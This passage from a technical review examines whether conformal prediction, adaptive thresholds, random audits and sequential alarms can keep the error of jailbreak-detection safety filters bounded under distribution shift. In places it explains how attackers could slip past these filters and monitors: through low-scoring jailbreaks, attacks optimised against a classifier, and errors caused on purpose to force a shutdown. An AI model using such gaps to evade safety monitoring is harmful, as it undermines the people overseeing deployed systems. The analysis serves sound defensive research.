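In the made-up run with 1,000 calibration prompts, a joint-error target of 5% allows the loosest threshold, which answers 80% of prompts. With B = 2, the target becomes 2.5%. The exact bound for the 24 errors at threshold 4 is about 3.4%, so the developer must use threshold 3, which answers 40%. For the small group whose density ratio is 21, the target would be 0.24%, and certifying it would take 1,257 error-free cases instead of the 59 needed for 5%.

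Other methods protect against every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) cites several that use different distance measures. To keep selective error at or below α under a shift of up to ε in total variation distance, the developer must certify a selective error of at most α − ε/c, where c is the answered share. In the made-up run, with α = 5% and ε = 1%, none of the five thresholds passes, even without a correction for searching among them. Joint error rises by at most ε, so a 5% joint-error target would still allow the loosest threshold.

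### Several known sources

If calibration data come from several sources, such as different products or families of jailbreaks, a developer can get a guarantee that holds for any mixture of them. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, compute a separate prediction set for each source and output every label that appears in at least one of these sets. The combined set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α for every source, and therefore for any mixture of them. The method doesn't need to know which source a new case came from, and it still works if the same input has different correct labels in different sources.

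Combining the sets makes a filter with two labels abstain more often. Suppose the filter uses one score for all sources, and three sources have conformal thresholds of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80. The combined set is the one with threshold 0.80, so the filter abstains on every harm score from 0.20 to 0.80, even if the hardest source never appears in deployment. Yang and Jin reduce the size of the sets by training a score for all the sources together, but a source that is hard to classify still determines much of the result.

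The corresponding rule for selective error applies the strictest of the sources' thresholds to all traffic. Any mixture of the sources has a selective error of at most α if every source meets that limit at the shared threshold. A strict-to-loose scan ensures this because each source must pass at every stricter threshold before reaching its own. If developers pick the loosest threshold that passes on a Bonferroni grid, a source may meet the limit at its own threshold but exceed it at a stricter one, since selective error can rise as the threshold tightens. In one of Zhou and Wang's simulations, applying the strictest threshold made the classifier abstain on nearly all inputs.

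### A source that nobody has seen

The mixture guarantee covers only mixtures of the known sources. Hore and colleagues go somewhat further. For each new case, their method picks the source with the most data nearby and calibrates mainly on that source's nearby cases. Deployed traffic then doesn't have to be a mixture of the sources, but every new case must lie in a region where at least one source has data, and the correct label for a given input must follow the same distribution in every source and in deployment. Even then, set coverage holds only approximately.

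A new kind of jailbreak may satisfy neither condition. Hore and colleagues note that without assumptions on the distributions, no useful prediction set can guarantee coverage for every possible test distribution. As with a single rare prompt, the calibration data look the same whether the new prompts are harmful or benign, so the filter would have to abstain on nearly all of them to keep its guarantee.

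Rahman and colleagues faced this limit when they tested their role-based thresholds for tool calls on tools that were not in the calibration data. Separate thresholds for each role transferred more reliably than a single threshold, but they report this as a measurement because the original certificate does not cover the new tools.

An assumption about how sources arise can extend the guarantee to a new source. Hore and colleagues mention hierarchical models, in which the sources are random draws from a common population. The rank argument then applies to whole sources. Suppose a developer has data on 19 families of jailbreaks and knows the strictest passing threshold that any of them requires for a miss rate of 1%. If the next family is exchangeable with those 19, the chance that it requires an even stricter threshold is at most 1 in 20. With only three known families, the chance could be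 1 in 4, however many prompts the developer has from each.

This assumption is plausible for machines from different factories or patients from different hospitals, but much less plausible for jailbreaks, because attackers design each new family to get past filters that stop the old ones.

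## Can monitoring during use keep the error bounded?

A system that receives labels while it runs can adjust its threshold, or stop answering when errors become too frequent. Such monitoring can hold a long-run average near a target on any sequence of cases, and it can limit the chance of a false alarm. It cannot prevent the first errors after a sudden change, because the system answers each case before it learns the label. The guarantees also require labels for the cases the system answered, and a safety filter usually has none for the prompts it passed.

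### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed a method for streams whose distribution changes in unknown ways. It builds each prediction set at a working level αₜ instead of the fixed target α, and updates that level when the true label arrives:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. An error lowers αₜ, which makes later sets larger, so the filter abstains more often. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, the value in their experiments, each error lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points and each correct set raises it by 0.05 percentage points.

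The proof assumes nothing about the data. When αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. When it exceeds 1, the set is empty and always misses, so αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. An error rate far from α over a long period would have pushed αₜ out of this range, and adding up the updates gives

|average error over T cases − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

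With α₁ = 10%, the right side is 181/T, which is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. A larger γ tightens the bound and speeds up adaptation, but it also makes αₜ swing, so that the sets are sometimes too large and sometimes too small.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. The adaptive sets' coverage, averaged over 500 trading days, stayed near the 90% target, even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when sets with a fixed level failed. This is good evidence that the method can follow real drift, but a 500-day average can hide a short burst of errors, since 25 misses in a row change it by only five percentage points.

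### What a long-run average permits

Here is a made-up sequence of ten prompts, with α = 20% and a large step size of γ = 0.1.

| Prompts | αₜ | Prediction set | True label | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 20% to 24% | {benign} | benign | no |
| 4 to 8 | 26% to 34% | both labels | either | no |
| 9 | 36% | {benign} | harmful | yes |
| 10 | 28% | {benign} | harmful | yes |

Two of the ten sets are wrong, which is exactly 20%, and αₜ then returns to 20%, so the sequence could repeat indefinitely. The errors are the last two sets. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, 900 correct sets followed by 100 wrong ones would also return αₜ to its starting value. An attacker with a prompt that the filter confidently scores as benign could cause such a run of errors.

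The method's guarantee holds only on average over the stream of prompts, so it gives no bound for the next prompt. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker for this reason.

The long-run guarantee doesn't bound selective error either. Prompts 4 to 8 go to a reviewer, so the filter gives only five verdicts. Two of them are wrong, which makes its selective error 40%, twice the target. An operator could meet a 10% long-run target without a classifier by assigning both labels to nine prompts in every ten and no label to the tenth.

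### Errors that nobody reports

The update needs a label for every case, but reviewers normally see only the prompts on which the filter abstains. Suppose an operator applies the same kind of update to the joint error, tightening the answering threshold after a wrong verdict and loosening it otherwise. If the system counts a passed prompt as correct whenever nobody complains, harmful prompts that pass unnoticed will loosen the threshold.

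If people report a fraction r of the errors, the update steers the reported error towards α, and the true joint error can rise to α/r. With a 1% target and one error in 20 reported, that is 20%. (The error stops rising earlier if the filter makes fewer mistakes than that when it answers everything.)

The missing reports are also one-sided, because a user whose harmless prompt was blocked may appeal, but an attacker whose prompt got through will not report it. If the filter has separate thresholds for passing and blocking, this feedback makes it block less and pass more. Labels from the review queue don't correct this, because those prompts score between the thresholds and provide little information about a harmful prompt that passes with a score of 0.03.

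A burst of errors lasts longer when labels arrive late. If a platform receives 10,000 prompts a day and labels take three days, the threshold always lags the traffic by 30,000 prompts. Leong notes that labels for production safety systems typically don't arrive in real time, so periodic evaluation may reveal a problem only after days or weeks.

### Random audits

An operator can get unbiased feedback by sending a random sample of answered cases to a human reviewer, regardless of the cases' scores or whether anyone complained. The error rate in this sample estimates the selective error.

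Audits take a lot of work when harm is rare. In the earlier example of a million prompts, the filter passed 950,000, of which 300 were harmful, for a miss rate of 30%. Auditors would have to read about 9,500 passed prompts for a 95% chance of finding even one harmful prompt. At a minute each, that takes about 160 hours. If 2% of prompts were harmful and the filter's error rates stayed the same, auditors would have to read only about 470 for the same chance.

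The operator can save work by auditing suspicious prompts more often and weighting each audited prompt by the inverse of its audit probability. For example, auditors might read 20% of the passed prompts that score above 0.10 and 0.5% of the others, with weights of 5 and 200. Every passed prompt must have some chance of an audit, or attackers could use the kinds of prompts that are never audited. A single harmful prompt found in the rarely audited group counts as 200, which makes the estimate noisy.

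A second classifier can help choose suspicious cases to audit. Leong studied 49 attacks that an algorithm had optimised until the classifier DeBERTa scored them as safe. Llama Guard's scores differed enough from DeBERTa's to flag 37 of them, so auditing such differences would have found most of these attacks, though the other 12 got past both models.

Audits also slow down adaptive conformal inference. At an audit rate of 1%, each error found has to count as 100 errors. With γ = 0.005, a single error found would then move αₜ by 50 percentage points. To avoid such jumps, the operator has to use a much smaller γ, which makes the threshold adapt much more slowly.

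### An alarm the operator can check at any time

An operator can also leave the threshold alone and stop answering once there is strong evidence of too many errors. Repeating an ordinary test every day would eventually produce a false alarm by chance. The betting game used earlier to certify a threshold avoids this if the gambler now bets that the filter will be wrong. The gambler starts with one unit, and each audited answer multiplies the money by

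1 + κ(e − α),

where e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and the gambler chooses the stake κ, between 0 and 1/α, before seeing the label. As before, the money ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, in this case if the error rate never exceeds α. The operator can look after every audit and run the game for years without weakening this guarantee.

With α = δ = 5% and κ = 3.16, a wrong answer multiplies the money by 4 and a right one by 0.84. The filter stops answering when the money reaches 20, so three wrong answers at the start would stop it. The table shows roughly how long the alarm takes to go off if the error rate is too high from the beginning, the stake suits that rate, and auditors read 1% of answers.

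| Selective error | Audited answers before alarm | All answers before alarm | Wrong verdicts by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,000 | 300,000 | 18,000 |
| 10% | 145 | 14,500 | 1,450 |
| 20% | 21 | 2,100 | 430 |

δ limits the chance of a false alarm but not the number of wrong verdicts before a justified alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected detection delay is longer when the error has risen less.

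A long period with few errors makes the alarm less sensitive. After 100 right answers in the game above, the gambler has almost no money left and would need 15 wrong answers in a row to reach 20. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes starting a new game at every case and stopping when any of them reaches the limit. With so many games, a false alarm will eventually happen, and a classical result guarantees only that the average wait for one is at least 1/δ audits. To make this average at least 10,000 audits, an operator has to raise the limit from 20 to 10,000. Detecting an error rate of 20% then takes about 66 audits instead of 21.

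Podkopaev and Ramdas's main method compares the deployed error with the error on the original labelled sample. It computes an upper bound on the original error and a lower bound on the deployed error that holds at all times, giving each half of δ. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. If the upper bound is 3% and the tolerance is two percentage points, the lower bound has to pass 5%. A change in traffic that doesn't raise the error therefore seldom causes an alarm. The method also works when labels arrive late or only for some cases, although for a filter the labelled cases would have to be a random sample.

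When the deployed distribution keeps drifting, this method tracks the average error since monitoring began, which changes slowly. If the error rate is 2% over the first 10,000 audits and then jumps to 20%, the average passes 5% only after another 2,000 audits.

Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, want a monitor to adapt to mild shifts, raise an alarm for harmful ones and identify the cause. They start with a betting game against exchangeability, in which the gambler wins money when conformal p-values aren't spread evenly. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that such a game also reacts to harmless changes. The version in *WATCH* uses weighted conformal p-values to adapt to a change in the inputs. For a text filter, it would presumably have the same trouble with density ratios that made Leong's weights collapse.

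### Abstaining until there is evidence of safety

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, start from the opposite default, with a system that abstains until the evidence shows it can answer. Their method is meant for a specialised language model inside one organisation, such as a hospital, where a program called a verifier checks every output. Each of 15 thresholds has its own betting game, in which right outputs earn money and errors lose it. Because the verifier also checks withheld outputs, a threshold can pass before any user has seen an answer. The system uses the loosest threshold that has passed. With a 5% target and δ = 5%, a threshold needs 239 outputs without an error to pass, even at the largest stake the method allows.

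The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the selective error never exceeds α plus two terms. One term shrinks as the number of answers grows, and the other allows for drift. The theorem assumes that the error rate does not fall as the threshold loosens. If an attack suddenly raises the error at a threshold that has already passed, the drift term grows and the bound is no longer close to α.

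Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 16 constructed shifts, made by reordering two sets of questions, with ten runs each.

| Method | Runs that exceeded the target | Shifts with no answers at all | Average selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal selective acting | 0 of 160 | 9 of 16 | 3.2% |
| Conformal risk control | 36 of 160 | 9 of 16 | 4.2% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 of 160 | 0 of 16 | 13.7% |
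| Always answering | 160 of 160 | 0 of 16 | 25.3% |

The method never exceeded its target, but it answered nothing under nine of the 16 shifts, contrary to the abstract's claim that it answers in every setting. The comparison also puts adaptive conformal inference at a disadvantage, because that method doesn't guarantee that selective error stays below the target at every moment. On eight benchmarks without a constructed shift, the new method answered 53% of questions on average and again stayed within its targets.

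In another experiment, the researchers kept training the models between rounds. The method did not exceed its target in any of 100 runs, but those runs came from only five streams, which they extended with shuffled repeats. Shuffling removes much of the drift that the experiment was meant to include.

The larger obstacle for a safety filter is the need for a verifier, because a fast and reliable program for recognising harmful prompts could replace the filter itself. Khosravi and Huo mention a variant that checks only a fraction of outputs, which is closer to a random audit, but they leave the case of verifiers that make mistakes as an open problem.

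### Kotte's transfer tests

Kotte compared three approaches to keeping the average loss among answered cases at or below 10%. The comparison covered 16 transfers, in which a language model was calibrated on one dataset, such as news articles, and used on another, such as social media posts. A static threshold and an adaptive one each missed the target on 14 transfers, while a monitor that received a label for every case met it on all 16.

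The monitor succeeded by abstaining on essentially everything. Without abstention, the models' average loss on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%, so even a perfect score would have required abstaining on at least a third of cases. The monitor accepted 65% of outputs in an easier data-extraction task at the 10% target, with no errors, and 56% of outputs in one of the transfers when Kotte relaxed the target to 40%.

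The result for the adaptive threshold probably comes from a reversed sign. Kotte's system answers when its confidence score is at least λ, and the printed update is

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − lossₜ),

where the loss is 0 when the system abstains. An error therefore lowers λ, and the system answers more. In Gibbs and Candès's update the same sign is correct, because a lower αₜ means more caution. Kotte's explanation of the formula, the pseudocode and an appendix theorem about the "implemented update" all have the reversed sign.

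The reported results fit this reading. In the transfer from news to social media, Qwen2.5-3B answered 99% of cases with an average loss of 53%. The joint error was about five times the target, so a correct update would have kept tightening the threshold. Larger steps also reduced average abstention from 59% to 26%, when on such difficult data they should have increased it. Kotte plans to release the code on publication, which could show whether this reading is right. Until then, the 14 failures are poor evidence about adaptive conformal inference.

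A corrected update might well miss the target on most of these transfers too. Kotte notes that it would hold the joint error near 10%, so if the system answered 20% of cases, its selective error would be about 50%.

In an earlier run with gradual drift, the adaptive method reduced failures from 15 of 25 settings to one. This doesn't show that the update had the right sign, because a reversed update abstains more and more as long as the joint error stays below the target.

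Kotte also argues that no method can guarantee the selective error at all times if only answered cases get labels, because an adversary can make the first answer wrong, which puts the error rate at 100%. The argument is sound, but it applies equally when every case gets a label, because the label still arrives after the answer. Labels for abstained cases do offer a more limited benefit, which is that they let the system test a threshold before using it. A monitor that received labels only for its own answers missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers.

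### Monitors that need no labels

Some monitors use only the filter's inputs or scores. Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 harm scores with 100 scores from the start of the stream. It raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions exceeds a limit, which comes from 50 simulated streams without a shift.

Leong tested this monitor in 800 runs, covering four classifiers, five kinds of shift and two window sizes. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm sounded after the shift began and stayed silent on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 prompts, the alarm sounded an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift began, when about 40 of the prompts in the window came from after the shift.

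This measures how well the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The traffic was benign before the shift and mostly harmful after it, so even a filter that classified every prompt correctly would have set off the alarm. A dangerous attack can be much harder to detect, because a successful jailbreak gets low scores, as benign prompts do, and a rare one will usually be absent from a window of 100 prompts.

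The monitor's false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high on mixed traffic like a production system's, unless Leong recalibrated the limit on similar traffic. The monitor also has no guarantee over an unlimited period, because the simulations covered only a fixed number of prompts.

Qian and colleagues built Persist-3 for a narrower purpose, to detect streams of attacks from unknown sources. A source is an attack method applied to a particular language model. For each known source, the detector compares the model's internal representation of each prompt with examples from that source, computes a conformal p-value, and averages −ln p over the last ten prompts. This average is about 1 for the source that produced the prompts and higher for the others. The detector raises an alarm if even the best-matching source has a high average three times in a row.

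Persist-3 detected 45.8% of unseen sources, compared with 64.8% for a rival that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. Persist-3's advantage is that it uses only the last 12 prompts, so an earlier source soon stops affecting the result. Adding either detector to an existing jailbreak defence and escalating every prompt after an alarm caught an additional 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

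Both detectors assume that the stream consists of attack prompts. In ordinary traffic, someone would first have to separate the attack prompts from everything else, and a filter that misses a new jailbreak can't do that. The method seems better suited to a single account that has already sent several suspicious prompts. Its alarm also doesn't limit the filter's error rate.

### After an alarm

If a filter stops answering, all its traffic goes to the fallback. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts a day, reviewers could read only 400, so the system would have to refuse or pass the other 9,600 by default. Refusing them would nearly shut down the chatbot, and passing them would leave them unfiltered, possibly during an attack. An attacker might cause errors on purpose to force a shutdown.

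The operator could instead tighten the threshold or reweight the old calibration set, but both have the limits described earlier. A new certificate will therefore often require labeling some of the new traffic.

Each recalibration also adds to the overall chance of failure. If an operator issues ten independent certificates in a year, each with δ = 5%, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 40%. Khosravi and Huo divide δ in advance, giving the j-th restart a share of 6/(π²j²). The first three shares are 61%, 15% and 7%, and their total never exceeds 100%, however many restarts there are.
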